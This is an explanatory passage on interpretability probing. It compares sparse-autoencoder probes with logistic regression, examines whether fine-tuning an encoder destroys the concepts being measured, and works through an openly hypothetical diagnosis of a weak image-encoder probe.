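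To avoid picking the best of many SAEs by test score, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation AUC. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options raised the test AUC. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no meaningful average gain with 2 to 1,024 training examples, or when the share of positive examples ranged from 5% to 95%. Compared directly with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, and did worse on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts.

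An SAE unit can be narrower than its label. One unit that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French translation, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that superposition also causes such failures, since it can make a concept nonlinear in the hidden states.

The result depended heavily on the baseline. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each unit's maximum over all tokens, they won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets. Giving the ordinary probes attention over tokens as well cut that share to 8.7%. The team's earlier results were more favorable to SAEs, and its post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the new ones "substantially more negative".

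Later work mostly agrees. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also report a negative result for SAEs in detecting harmful requests unlike those in training. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial hidden states whose true concepts are known. On the 4,096 most common concepts, logistic regression reached an F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88 (F1 combines precision and the share of positives found). The comparison is uneven because the regression had more than a million labelled examples and the SAE learned its units without labels, but it does show that an SAE can miss concepts that a weighted sum can detect almost perfectly. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces SAEs that clearly beat older ones on a popular benchmark but improve only marginally on the 113 datasets.

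Some results still favour SAE classifiers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and compared Kantamneni and colleagues' results with a positive result obtained using last-token baselines. They conclude that baselines matter, but that fully explaining the disagreement would require a comparison that holds the model, data, choice of units and classifier fixed. For diagnosis, an SAE is more useful for suggesting what a probe relies on than for replacing the probe.

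### Does testing an encoder change it?

Internò and colleagues argue that when every probe fails, fine-tuning the whole encoder on the labels to see whether it learns the concept can destroy what the researcher wants to measure. They tested several methods of recovering the force from their orbit model, using 50 sets of orbits outside the training conditions.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
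|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on frozen hidden states | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small neural network on frozen hidden states | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning changed the deeper blocks most. Among the units it changed most, the strongest correlations with the planet's speed and distance from the star fell by about 0.15.

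This is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can fail on a concept the original model encoded well, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning must cause such a failure. Every orbit in the fine-tuning data was around a star of the same mass, and this narrow data may have caused much of the collapse. Fine-tuning on stars of different masses would test that. The paper counts neural-network probes among its "invasive" methods, but a probe cannot alter frozen hidden states. In this experiment, the neural probe did about as well as the linear one.

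Fine-tuning can mislead in the other direction too. On simulated supernovae, the original models predicted the next step badly, and linear probes for the gas's internal energy had correlations of about 0.2 at best. Fine-tuning a whole model raised the correlation to 0.71 and cut the error from 140% to 18%. The model must have learned most of this during fine-tuning. A neural network trained on frozen hidden states still had an error of 125%, so this test didn't mask the failure as fine-tuning did. A score after fine-tuning measures how good a starting point the encoder is, but it doesn't explain why a probe failed.

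### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a researcher probes the average of a masked-image encoder's patch vectors for "contains a bicycle" and gets an AUC of only 0.74. The scores in this example are invented.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, 2,000 labels | 0.73 |
| Linear probe, 4,000 labels | 0.74 |
| Linear probe, 8,000 labels | 0.74 (0.75 on the training set) |
| Small neural network on the averaged vector, 8,000 labels | 0.75 |
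| Attentive probe with a linear classifier, 8,000 labels | 0.91 |
| The same attentive probe on an untrained encoder | 0.58 |

The researcher tuned the penalty at every size and chose the best layer on validation data. The learning curve is flat and the training score is almost as low as the test score, so a shortage of labels isn't the cause. The neural network gains only 0.01 on the same averaged vector, so a nonlinear code is unlikely to be the explanation. Reading the patches separately raises the AUC by 0.17, and the test on the untrained encoder shows that the attentive probe isn't detecting bicycles by itself. The likely cause is therefore the averaging of the patches.

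If so, the linear probe should do worst on small bicycles, because they fill few of the patches in the average. The researcher splits the bicycle photographs into halves by the size of the bicycle and compares each half with the same set of bicycle-free photographs. The linear probe's AUC is 0.63 for small bicycles and 0.85 for large ones, while the attentive probe's is 0.89 and 0.93. The prediction holds, so the researcher should keep the patch vectors separate instead of paying for more labels.
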